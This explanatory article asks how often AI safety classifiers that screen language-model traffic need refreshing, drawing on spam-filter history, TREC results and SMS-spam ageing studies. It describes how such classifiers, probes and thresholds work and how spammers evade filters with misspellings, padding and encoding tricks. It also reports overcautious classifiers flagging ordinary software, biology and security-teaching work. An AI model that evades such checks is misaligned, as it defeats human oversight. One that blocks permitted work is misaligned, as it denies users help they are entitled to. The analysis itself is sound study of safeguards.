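# How often AI safety classifiers must be refreshed: the evidence from spam filtering

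## What are spam filters and safety classifiers, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into wanted and unwanted mail. A safety classifier is a model that checks whether a prompt, a response or a whole conversation with a language model breaks a usage policy, the written rules on what people may do with that language model. Both take in text, usually compute a score, and attach one of a few labels. Engineers mostly build them from past examples, which become outdated as spammers change their wording, chatbot users find new things to ask for, and companies rewrite their rules.

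How often must operators refresh a safety classifier to keep it accurate? How much of the answer can we learn from spam filtering, where operators have dealt with changing traffic and hostile senders for much longer?

### What the two systems do

A mail filter reads a message's headers, text and links and decides where to put it. Microsoft 365, which hosts mail for organisations, gives each message a spam confidence level. A level of 5 or 6 counts as spam, and 7 to 9 as high-confidence spam. The organisation's administrator chooses what happens next, from moving the message to the junk folder to silently deleting it. Recipients and administrators can report mistakes, and Microsoft uses those reports to keep training the filter.

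A safety classifier screens the inputs and outputs of a language model, called the guarded model. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company's classifiers check every user request and whatever else the model reads, such as files, web search results and stored memory. Text from a web page can therefore trigger a classifier even if the user never typed it. Depending on the subject, the system then blocks the request or passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Some classifiers also screen the response as the guarded model generates it and can stop it partway through.

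In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from the early 2000s, Tom Fawcett judged that losing a legitimate email is usually far worse than letting a spam message through. Missed spam is a slight irritation, but a lost email may be important, and the recipient may never know it was sent. The harm is smaller if the filter moves the email to a junk folder, where it can still be recovered. Phishing, mail that tries to steal passwords or money, is an exception because letting it through can do serious harm. Microsoft always quarantines messages that its filter confidently identifies as phishing.

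Most of the harmful requests that a safety classifier misses probably lead to little harm, but a few could lead to a great deal. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the misuse it was concerned about included serious cyberattacks and the design of dangerous viruses. A false alarm means that a legitimate user gets a refusal or a weaker answer. Anthropic said that it had tuned the Fable 5 safeguards cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The harm from false alarms does accumulate. SC Media, a security news outlet, relayed complaints that the classifier on an earlier model, Opus 4.7, had flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching material on security.

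### Three ways to build a safety classifier

The most familiar design is a fine-tuned text classifier. Engineers train an existing language model further on labelled examples until it outputs a harmfulness score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They prompt a language model to write example requests and responses for each kind, vary the examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model give help that its policy forbids), and train the classifier on the results. Their output classifier updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the response once the score passes a set limit.

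A prompted classifier needs no training set for the particular policy. The operator gives a language model the policy and the message together and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models fine-tuned to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. A conventionally trained classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. Processing the policy with every message takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

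An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input rather than text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce for every token as it processes a conversation. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the conversation, adds a constant and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this takes little extra computation, because the guarded model has to compute the activations anyway and only the probe is added.

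Operators also chain these designs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision.

### Error rates, prevalence and the threshold

Two rates describe how often a classifier makes mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of spam or violating messages that it misses, and recall is one minus that rate. The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on prevalence, which is the share of all messages that are spam or violating.

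The invented counts below show how the same classifier, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, would perform on two streams of 100,000 messages.

| | Mailbox, half of it spam | Chatbot, 1 in 1,000 violating |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or violations caught | 45,000 | 90 |
| Spam or violations missed | 5,000 | 10 |
| Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Acceptable messages passed | 49,500 | 98,901 |
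| Share of flags that are correct | 98.9% | 8.3% |

The classifier's flags are nearly always right in the mailbox, but eleven out of twelve in the chatbot are of users who did nothing wrong, even though the classifier is just as good there.

An operator can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score at which the system starts to act. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent messages. Microsoft lets customers make this trade for bulk mail such as newsletters, which it scores by how likely the sender is to attract complaints. The default setting acts on scores of 7 and above, and the strict setting on 5 and above.

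Where the threshold belongs depends on prevalence and on the two costs. The expected cost per message is

prevalence × false negative rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

In a worked example, Fawcett supposes that a false alarm is about ten times as bad as a miss. Kramár and colleagues also use a factor of ten when they set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. But Fawcett's factor applies to single errors, while theirs applies to rates and so already allows for attacks being rare. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, their weighting would imply that a single miss is about a hundred times as bad as a single false alarm. That prevalence is only a supposition, but at anything near it, their weighting would make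 a miss the worse error, the opposite of Fawcett's assumption.

The threshold also makes it harder to tell whether a classifier has got worse. Suppose one misses 10% of violations in both January and June, but its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. It has become worse at telling violations from acceptable content, even though its miss rate is steady. A fair comparison holds the false positive rate fixed and compares miss rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares classifier designs this way, with thresholds set so that each refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same method can compare one classifier across months. If the miss rate returns to its old level once the operator has reset the threshold, the classifier needed only that reset. If the miss rate stays high, the classifier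 has lost some of its ability to separate the two classes. This method is hard to apply to prompted classifiers, because many of them return only a yes or no, without a score to which a threshold could be applied.

### What can drift

Drift is any change over time in the traffic, or in its correct labels, that can make a trained classifier less accurate. Write x for a message and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a message drawn from the current traffic is x and has the label y. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a survey of the field, define drift as a difference between this distribution at one time and at the next. The distribution factors in two ways:

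p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y).

Here p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the message, and p(x|y) is the probability of a message given its label. Three of these terms matter for a filter.

Prevalence, p(y), can change even when spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before. Fawcett cites one user who counted his mail for a month and found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Similarly, a new version of a language model that is much better at hacking could attract more people who want to misuse it. The share of violating requests would then rise, even if each request read like the old ones.

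Input drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of messages a classifier receives, while the correct label for any given message stays the same. Spammers cause it on purpose when they write "v.ia.g.ra" to get past a word filter. It can also happen innocently, as when programmers start pasting in whole repositories instead of a few lines of code, and a classifier trained on short prompts must classify very long ones.

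Label drift is a change in p(y|x): the same message now deserves a different label. A newsletter that a reader signed up for turns into spam, for that reader, once they have lost interest and want it gone. With safety classifiers the usual cause is a decision by the company, since the labels come from its policy. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it began to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, so a routine virology question that used to pass now belongs on the other side of the line. (Anthropic itself calls the new line overly broad and hopes to narrow it.)

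These kinds of drift overlap more than the algebra suggests. An increase in spam also changes p(x), and when the text alone doesn't determine the label, it can change p(y|x) too. For example, a request to probe a network for weaknesses may come from a hired tester or an intruder. If intruders become more common, the same request is more likely to be a violation, even though the policy hasn't changed. Label drift in the strict sense excludes such cases because it covers only changes in what the correct answer is.

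Input drift can cause a trained classifier to make errors, although much of the literature calls it "virtual" and calls label drift "real". *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) argues roughly that real drift makes the classifier's decision boundary obsolete and so requires adaptation, while virtual drift leaves the boundary unaffected. That is true of the correct boundary, but a trained classifier only approximates that boundary from the examples it was given. "v.ia.g.ra" was always spam, but a filter trained before that spelling appeared had no example of it. The distinction matters more for monitoring. An operator can often detect input drift by comparing this month's messages with last month's, whereas detecting label drift, a change in p(y|x), typically requires freshly labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection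 Methods* (2026) notes.

Drift also varies in timing and can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Fawcett recounts that in April 2003 spammers suddenly flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign faded fast, and most of the words peculiar to it soon lost their value as evidence of spam. Disguised spellings spread gradually, with old and new forms both in use for a time. The word "christmas" surges late in the year, presumably every year, which makes it an example of recurring change. Fawcett describes spam as a mix of overlapping constant, periodic and episodic topics, so a filter faces all these kinds of change at once. The same is probably true for a chatbot, where a new policy takes effect on a set day, habits of use shift over months, and homework questions return with the school term.

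### What counts as a refresh

A refresh is any update that changes a classifier's decisions, and the refresh interval, or cadence, is the time between consecutive refreshes. How often to refresh a classifier depends on the type of update, because some types take much more work than others.

Retraining takes the most work. It requires new examples with trustworthy labels, and OpenAI describes gathering enough of them as slow and costly. The operator must also decide how much old data to keep. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which discards old data, from full-history retraining, which keeps all of it. If the window is short, a filter may lose what it learned from one Christmas's email before the next Christmas.

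Moving a threshold requires no training, though choosing a good new value takes some labelled traffic. Adding a rule, such as a block on one sender's domain, takes about as little work. Microsoft says changes to its anti-spam policies, which contain settings of this kind, can take up to an hour to apply. An operator could make such changes daily, or several times in an afternoon if necessary.

Editing the policy text is enough to refresh a prompted classifier, and the change applies from the next verdict. OpenAI says its internal tool of this type lets it update policies faster than by retraining a classifier. For a fine-tuned classifier or a probe, the edit has no effect until someone relabels or regenerates the examples and trains it again.

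A refresh can reach different users at different times. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the biology classifier was updated on August 6, 2026, in Anthropic's own apps and platform. The versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow later. Until then, either the old or the new classifier could check the same question about a virus, depending on which company's servers the customer was using.

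## How do email providers keep their filters current?

A large email provider puts each message through several filters and updates them at different speeds. A sender's score can change while a spam campaign is still running, but the model that classifies the text may stay the same for days or weeks. This is partly because adding to a count takes far less computation than retraining a model on millions of messages. Spammers also change some things much faster than others, which explains much of the remaining difference.

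### Gmail's layers

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google protected Gmail in 2007. The system combined rules written by engineers, rules inferred from examples by a learning program, clustering, and a reputation score for each sender. Clustering groups similar messages, which can help a provider recognise thousands of slightly different emails as one mailing. Many of these parts overlapped, so one could catch spam that another missed.

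The reputation score could change very quickly. Google counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as a domain or an IP address (the numerical address of the sending machine). The counts drew on both the filter's own classifications and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail immediately labelled messages from sources with very low scores as spam.

Suppose a company's mail server has sent 1,000 messages, 10 of them spam. A spammer then breaks into it and sends 1,000 spam messages within an hour. Spam rises from 1% to about 50% of the mail from that address, without any retraining. The real formula presumably gives extra weight to recent mail, because otherwise a server with years of clean mail could send a great deal of spam before its score fell.

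Taylor and colleagues call this a simple form of online semi-supervised learning. The system keeps updating as new data comes in ("online") and learns partly from its own classifications, without a human label for every message ("semi-supervised"). Both the classifications and the clicks can be wrong.

The learned rules took far more work. Google's program mixed features of decision trees and logistic regression, two standard ways of combining many clues into one verdict. It ran across many processors because no single machine could hold all the training messages. Engineers did not have to decide how much weight to give each clue. Taylor and colleagues do not say how often Google reran the program.

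Taylor and colleagues describe spam evolving at two speeds. The slow kind followed mail providers' adoption of SPF and DKIM, two systems that let a recipient's provider check whether a message really comes from the domain it claims. Spammers responded by sending from reputable free email services, whose mail passes those checks. They opened thousands of accounts and used human solvers to get past the picture puzzles meant to block automated registration. Spam evolves faster in a dedicated campaign, such as a phishing attack on the customers of one bank, where the source and content "can evolve hourly" as the spammer reacts to each of the provider's countermeasures. A filter therefore has to learn from a small number of examples while the campaign is still going on, and the engineers listed rapid response to new campaigns among their unsolved problems.

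*In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Bursztein, 2016) adds that attacks on Gmail came in bursts at unpredictable times, and that it was not uncommon to see 40 times as many as the day before. Google therefore built an emergency system for attacks that got past its other defences. When attackers found a way to run harmful commands through Windows shortcut files, Google used the system to block every attachment of that type. Google didn't have to collect examples and train a model first, but the block also stopped any harmless shortcut files. When Gmail recognised a phishing link only after delivery, it could still put a red warning banner above the email.

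But Bursztein also advises against releasing each improvement as soon as it is ready. Spammers constantly send test messages to find out what gets through. If the provider changes one thing at a time, spammers can work out which change stopped them and look for a way around it. This is harder when the provider releases several changes together. An operator who looks only at the filter's accuracy on last week's mail would miss this reason for a longer refresh interval.

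### How quickly the mail changes

Fawcett tried to measure the drift. He knew of no public collection of one person's spam and legitimate mail in chronological order, so for 2002 he combined another man's spam, about 146 messages a week, with his own saved legitimate mail, about 12 a week. Spam made up about 67% to 99% of this composite mailbox each week. That level is probably too high for an ordinary user, because archives like the one he used tend to hold more spam than most people get. The daily swing between 32% and 90%, by contrast, came from a real mailbox.

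Such swings affect which filter is best. If a false alarm is treated as ten times as bad as a miss, misses carry about 4% of the total weight in a filter's score on the day with 32% spam, and about 47% on the day with 90% spam. Fawcett concluded that a filter that outperforms others at one end of this range may do worse than them at the other. An operator could correct for much of this by moving the filter's threshold.

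The words in the spam changed as well. Fawcett compared a word's count in each week of 2002 with its weekly average. He recorded a burst if the word appeared more than four times that week and a chi-squared test gave a probability below 1% that chance would produce such a gap. Words like "free" and "click" recurred on and off. "Nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" all burst in week 18, during a wave of emails offering a share of a fortune stuck in a Nigerian bank. With 52 tests per word, some bursts are bound to occur by chance, but four related words bursting in the same week is unlikely to be a coincidence.

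A filter retrained monthly could have missed most of that wave and learned its vocabulary only when the wave was nearly over. Weekly retraining would have helped somewhat. But even weekly retraining is too slow for a campaign that lasts only a day or two, so the provider has to rely on sender reputations or an emergency rule.

Emergency rules can be crude. In 2002 a large number of unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spammers used them to flood the rest of the world. Fawcett recounts that some internet providers responded quickly by blocking all email from certain Asian countries for a short time, including every legitimate message.

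### Published schedules

Microsoft (2007) set out how often it updated the spam filters in Exchange Server 2007, mail software that organisations ran on their own machines. Customers with a standard licence received new data for the content filter, which judges the text, every two weeks, while those with an enterprise licence received it daily. Enterprise customers also received sender reputations several times a day and signatures of known spam as needed, possibly several times a day.

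At Microsoft, much as at Gmail, senders and known messages changed faster than the model of what spam looks like. Microsoft noted in its documentation that the content filter's data stays useful for longer than its other spam data. The filter's update interval, either two weeks or one day, depended on the customer's licence, so neither figure measures how quickly the filter became outdated. Microsoft stopped producing updates for it in November 2016 and warned that the existing version would probably become less effective over time.

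Yahoo Mail retrained its antispam models more often, every few hours, according to the trade news site InfoQ's (2010) report on a company talk. The retraining ran on a separate group of computers from the one that scored incoming mail, and the whole system handled 5 billion deliveries a day. Yahoo recomputed the machine learning models for content categories on its home page only once a week. That may have been enough because readers don't usually try to defeat the system, even though their interests change.

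Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Bursztein gives a retraining interval for Gmail's text classifier. The open-source filter SpamAssassin is much easier to study because its developers publish their procedures and their failures.

SpamAssassin checks each message against many rules and adds up the scores of those that match. The threshold for spam is 5.0 points. The developers choose the scores together to classify as many messages as possible correctly, so a new rule can change the best score for all the others. At one time the Apache SpamAssassin project told users that this made daily or weekly updates impractical. Rescoring a new set of rules took about four weeks, and the most recent round at that point had processed some 1.7 million messages. Users got the new rules only with the next version of the program, which could take many months to arrive.

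The project later marked that explanation as obsolete. Apache SpamAssassin now distributes rules and scores separately from the program, potentially within minutes of a new rule being ready. Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains that the evidence for the scores comes from volunteers, who sort their own mail into spam and legitimate messages, run the current rules on it every night, and upload a log of which rules matched. The messages stay on the volunteers' machines. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend*, a program then uses the previous day's accuracy figures to select which rules to activate, checks the rule files for errors, and publishes the result.

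*Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, a 2026 message from Hardin, one of the developers, describes how the rescoring program runs every night at 02:25 UTC. The program uses logs from the last two days for rules that need only the message itself. Volunteers run tests only on Saturdays for rules that need an online lookup, so the program accepts logs up to seven days old for those rules.

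Sometimes filters are not refreshed. In April 2026 the program stopped because it required logs covering 100,000 legitimate messages for the online rules, and the available logs covered only 66,682. Because of a flaw in the script, it also didn't try to rescore the other rules. Users received no update, not even corrections the developers had already made. Hardin expected the system to take about a week to recover, and proposed keeping the old scores for whichever group of rules lacked data.

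An earlier gap lasted longer. In March 2023, a user who suspected a fault filed an Apache SpamAssassin bug report, *For more than 15 days I've been getting "no fresh updates were available"*. The project had only 5,105 of the 60,000 recent spam messages it required. A developer replied that the system was working as designed, since scores from so small a sample might be bad. The filter was nominally refreshed every day, but it had gone more than two weeks without a refresh because too little freshly sorted mail was coming in. A safety classifier whose operator has few trustworthy labels could run into the same limit, however much computing power is available.

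### A better encoder

Frequent retraining works against some tricks. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, cite experiments by Lowd and Meek on spam padded with words typical of legitimate mail. Simple word-counting filters were extremely vulnerable to the padding, but frequent retraining could reduce the damage. Once a filter has trained on enough padded spam, the borrowed words count less in a message's favour. Bhowmick and Hazarika add that retraining worked well enough to make spammers switch from one disguise to another. The filter then has to learn the new disguise, and the cycle repeats.

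Google developed an encoder that makes altered spellings less useful for disguising spam. An encoder turns text into numbers so that a classifier can process it. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that represents each word as a list of 256 numbers. Google trained it on pairs of words so that typos and deliberate character changes would make little difference to the result. Ideally, the classifier then receives nearly the same numbers for "v.ia.g.ra" as for "viagra", even if that misspelling never appeared in its training data.

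Google (2023) replaced the encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec. It reports that the spam detection rate improved by 38%, the false positive rate fell by 19.4%, and the model needed 83% less time on the company's AI chips. If the 38% is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the test, because the new one can't have caught more than 100%. That seems low for Gmail as a whole, so perhaps Google measured the text classifier alone, or used spam that had already got past other layers.

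Changing the encoder also means retraining the classifier, and Google doesn't say how recent the old version's training data was, so newer data might explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since Google was presumably retraining the old version regularly.

Fawcett had predicted two decades earlier that much of the work on spam filters would shift from combining clues to generating ones that keep up with new distortions. A classifier with such an encoder should need fewer refreshes to deal with misspellings and look-alike letters. It would still need new examples, or help from another layer, when spammers invent a scam and describe it in ordinary words.

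### How much is a fresh label worth?

From 2005 to 2007 the US standards agency NIST included a test of spam filters, called the spam track, in TREC, its annual conference on text retrieval. The organisers gave each filter emails one at a time. The filter labelled each message and scored how likely it was to be spam, then received the correct label and could learn from it before the next message arrived. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes this as a simulation of ideal user feedback. In effect, the filter could be refreshed after every message.

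The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An error of 0.01% means one pair in 10,000 is in the wrong order. The measure doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

Real users read their mail in batches and report mistakes late. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a test that simulated this by withholding the correct labels for a random interval, averaging 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of mail. The best filter's error over all four collections together rose from 0.0295% with immediate labels to 0.1914% with delayed ones, a more than sixfold increase.

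That comparison partly reflects how the organisers built the collections. For the public English one, they paired legitimate emails from the web with spam from May 2006 and altered the headers so that both seemed to come from the same period. Such spam can't show how real spam drifts over that period. In the real mailbox of a user called Mr X, delayed labels raised the same filter's error only from 0.0363% to 0.0651%, and another filter's error fell from 0.0809% to 0.0633%. In the second private mailbox, however, the delay made every filter worse.

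In 2007 the organisers made the test conditions harsher. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* contains all 75,419 messages that one server received between April 8 and July 6 of that year. In the "delayed" test, the filters got correct labels for the first 10,000 messages and none after that. If the mail arrived at a steady rate, they had labels for about 12 days and then none for about 11 weeks. In the "partial" test, the filters got labels throughout, but only for some recipients' mail. The table gives the errors of three filters, from NIST's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008).

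| Filter | Immediate: a label after every message | Delayed: labels for the first 10,000 messages only | Partial: labels for some recipients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo (wat2) | 0.0077% | 0.0207% | 0.1087% |
| Fudan University (fdw1) | 0.0198% | 0.0223% | 0.1066% |
| Heilongjiang Institute of Technology (hitir2) | 0.0644% | 0.0876% | 0.1356% |

For these filters, it mattered more whose mail was labeled than how recent the labels were. All three did worst when only some people's mail was labeled, even though those labels were fresh throughout. Going 11 weeks without labels barely raised the Fudan filter's error, but learning from only some people's mail made it five times as high.

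The delayed test also doesn't isolate the effect of label age, because its filters have far fewer labels than those with immediate feedback, as well as older ones. The organisers found no substantial "de-learning" in the filters' error curves as the delay grew, which suggests that the filters mostly missed the chance to improve and did not get much worse.

The result was worse on a later collection of Mr X's mail, which covered about seven months and had labels for only the first 20,000 of its 161,975 messages. The error of another Waterloo filter, wat3, rose tenfold on this collection, from 0.0076% to 0.0787%, compared with a rise from 0.0055% to 0.0086% on the public collection. The longer wait may explain the difference. But only 5% of Mr X's messages were legitimate, so the labelled part may have contained only about 1,000 legitimate messages, too few for the filter to learn from well.

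Filters could also do well with few labels if they selected which messages to have labeled. In another test, each filter could request labels for 1,000 messages in the public collection. Waterloo's wat4 reached an error of 0.0145%, compared with 0.0105% when it received the first 10,000 labels and 0.0057% when it received all of them. The best filters in this test requested labels for messages with scores close to the threshold, where their classifications were least certain.

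Campaigns that change by the hour make some fast layer necessary, but it is much harder to learn from the providers' schedules how often to retrain the slower text model. Yahoo had the computers to retrain every few hours, Microsoft sold its customers either a two-week or a one-day interval, and SpamAssassin retrains every night if volunteers have sorted enough mail. Measuring the effect of the interval would require running one filter over the same mail several times, retraining it hourly, then daily, then weekly, and comparing the errors. The 2006 test came fairly close with its delay of several days, which made the leading filter worse and one of its competitors better in Mr X's mailbox.

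## How fast does a text-message spam filter decay without retraining?

*SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained four versions of the same text-message spam filter on data ending in 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021, and measured how much later spam each version caught. The oldest version missed between 17% and 40% of the spam from 2018 to 2023. The paper concludes that operators must keep retraining on fresh messages. But the 2018 version still caught more than 98% of the spam from early 2023, over four years after its training data ended. Many of the oldest version's misses may also have had little to do with its age.

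### Four versions of one filter

Text messages are private, so researchers have few public collections of them. Li and colleagues took their oldest data from the UCI collection of 2012, which holds 747 spam messages and 4,827 legitimate ones. The ExAIS collection of 2015, which came from 20 phone users, added 2,350 spam messages and 2,890 legitimate ones.

The spam for later years came from people who complained by posting screenshots of it on Twitter or on Weibo, a similar Chinese network. A program searched for such posts from January 2018 to September 2023, picked out the screenshots and converted them to text, which yielded 76,577 different spam messages. The date of the post stood in for the date of the message. Spammers could also plant false examples this way.

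Each version of the filter started from multilingual BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. The 2012 version was then trained on 80% of the UCI collection, and the 2015 version on 80% of both old collections. The 2018 version added the social-media spam through 2018, and the 2021 version added the social-media spam from 2019 to 2021. The table shows each version's recall in per cent. The columns for 2018 to 2023 cover the first quarter of each year.

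| Training data up to | UCI (2012) | ExAIS (2015) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 99.0 | 62.6 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 60.3 | 82.6 | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| 2015 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| 2018 | 98.1 | 89.5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| 2021 | 97.1 | 88.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 100 |

A version's scores are a fair test of ageing only after its training period ends, which means from 2022 on for the 2021 version and from 2019 on for the 2018 version. The 2021 version, for example, was trained on spam from 2019 to 2021, and Li and colleagues don't mention removing training messages from the quarterly tests, so the tests before 2022 may include messages it was trained on.

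The paper also gives two different figures for the 2012 version's initial recall on the UCI collection, 99.03% in the table and 94.85% in the accompanying text. That test contained only about 150 spam messages, so the figures differ by about six messages, and the later drop in recall is large either way.

### Age or source?

Recall did not keep falling as the spam got newer, as it should have if age had caused the drop. The 2012 version caught 76% of the spam in early 2018 and 78% in early 2023, and its recall rose and fell in between. Its second-worst score came on the ExAIS collection, which was only three years newer than its training data.

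The 2015 version's performance is even harder to explain by age. This refresh used more and newer training data than the 2012 version, yet it was worse at catching future spam in all six quarters, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The later messages also differed from the old ones in language and in how they were collected. About 96% of the Weibo spam was in Chinese, while the Twitter spam was 35% English, 26% Indonesian and 20% Spanish. Altogether, fewer than one in five of the later messages were in English, the language of the UCI spam. The later messages were also ones that had bothered somebody enough to post a complaint, and a program had extracted their text from pictures, sometimes with errors. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of these differences on the 2012 version from the effect of the spam being newer.

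Another test in the same paper complicates this explanation, because a new source did almost no harm. Li and colleagues trained one filter without any Weibo spam, which left hardly any Chinese in its training data. It still caught 99.3% of a set of test spam that came mostly from Weibo. A filter trained without any Twitter spam caught 98.8% of a set that came mostly from Twitter. Perhaps a filter trained on tens of thousands of varied spam messages can recognise spam from almost any source. But it could also get such scores by flagging nearly every unfamiliar message.

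### The missing false alarms

The ageing experiment tracked only recall over time. A filter that flagged every message would have scored 100% in every quarter.

Li and colleagues had no legitimate text messages from after 2015. The legitimate messages in their training data all came from the two old collections, and the social-media messages were all spam. A filter could do very well on such data by learning that anything unlike an old legitimate text is spam.

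There are signs that this happened. Li and colleagues trained a filter on all four collections, in which 91% of the messages were spam, and tested it on a balanced set that used ordinary tweets as stand-ins for legitimate texts. Its false positive rate was 70.8%. Adding such tweets to the training data cut that rate to 0.7% but also lowered recall from 99.2% to 96.4%.

They also took a filter trained on text messages and tested it on a collection of emails. It caught 85% of the spam, but only 55% of the emails it flagged were spam. Since almost half the collection was spam, the filter must have flagged about 65% of the legitimate emails.

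Even the perfect recall scores look suspicious. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 of the collected screenshots by hand and found that 52 did not show spam texts. Unless they removed such mistakes from the quarterly tests, the 2021 version could only have reached 100% recall by flagging them as spam too.

None of this proves that the 2018 version was flagging messages indiscriminately, since it had trained on much less social-media spam. Its steady recall shows only that it kept flagging spam. Li and colleagues didn't publish its false positive rate on newer messages, so we don't know whether it could still distinguish spam from a real delivery notice in 2023.

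### Old data, different models

In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman, Ikram and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same UCI collection, then tested them on spam reported between 2020 and 2023. Five older kinds of model, including a support vector machine and two small neural networks, caught only 7% to 29% of it. Mixtral, a large open language model fine-tuned on the same old messages, caught 81%. None of the six wrongly flagged more than 2% of the legitimate test messages.

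The gap in time was the same for all six models, so a filter's training year does not by itself determine how fast it decays. The older kinds learned almost entirely from a few thousand text messages. Mixtral's developers had already trained it on a vast amount of other writing, some of it probably from long after 2012 and perhaps including complaints about the same scams that appear in the test.

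The older models' starting scores are doubtful, though. Three of the five have identical results on the old collection to two decimal places. A fourth, the random forest, supposedly missed 0.13% of the spam, less than one message in a test set of about 150. The researchers may have counted training messages too, but a fall to 29% or lower is too large for that to explain.

The researchers then put five recent spam messages into Mixtral's prompt as examples, without training it further. Recall rose from 81.1% to 92.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.5%. This refresh took very little effort and eliminated about 60% of the misses. Some of the gain may have come from recognizing near copies, if the five examples belonged to the same spam campaigns as the test messages.

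Adding examples to a prompt can make a filter better or worse, depending on which examples are chosen. In a separate test on a mix of old and new messages, GPT-4 caught 86% of the spam with no examples in its prompt, 75% with ten randomly chosen spam messages, and about 95% with carefully chosen examples. An operator who adds whatever spam arrived this week could make a prompted filter worse, and should test the new prompt before using it.

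### Filters in use

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, September 2026) tested three phone apps, three online services and 11 downloadable models. The researchers sent messages to the apps from a new SIM card so that the apps couldn't rely on the sender's reputation. Every system missed more than 5% of the spam. The three apps missed 8%, 24% and 27%, and one online service missed 85%.

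Salman and colleagues suggest that some of the downloadable models may miss so much spam because their training data is old. They could be right, but they didn't know what data the models were trained on, and they didn't compare each filter's results over time. So an app that misses 27% of spam today may have missed just as much when it was released.

Their own filter is more informative. They trained a BERT model on about 57,000 messages from many sources, dated 2012 to 2024. It missed 1.1% of the spam in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the legitimate messages. It also caught 910 of 913 scam texts from 2024 that the public had reported to a separate website. Only 15% of those texts were very close in meaning to a spam message in their collection, so the filter wasn't just recognising near copies.

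This result shows that a filter trained on broad data can handle a new source with almost no loss of recall. It shows little about ageing, because the training data ran up to 2024. The result is more convincing than the high scores in *SpamDam*, because this filter had a low false positive rate, at least on legitimate messages from its own collection.

Even when new, the same filter did badly against some disguises. It caught 99% of 300 ordinary spam messages, but only 41% after Salman and colleagues applied a disguise that changes how a computer encodes the text but barely changes how it looks. A spammer using such a disguise could get many messages past this filter on its first day, so the date of a filter's last refresh is a poor guide to how well it will do against a new trick.

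Training on disguised spam, often called hardening, helped more against some disguises than others. Salman and colleagues compared a version trained on just two disguises with one trained on all of them. One of the two disguises altered the visible wording, and on five others that did so in a similar way, the first version's recall was at most 2.3 percentage points lower. On the encoding disguise, it caught 79.7% of spam, while the fully trained version caught 99.5%. More examples of a familiar disguise would probably add little, but a few examples from a new family of disguises could help a lot.

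### How fast, then?

The 2018 version in *SpamDam* gives the slowest estimate of decay. Its miss rate rose from just under 1% in early 2019 to 1.7% in early 2023, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. At an average of roughly 3,300 messages per quarter, the total rise amounts to about 25 more missed messages per quarter. The true decay is probably faster, because a filter that flags unfamiliar messages by default can keep its miss rate low while its false alarms increase.

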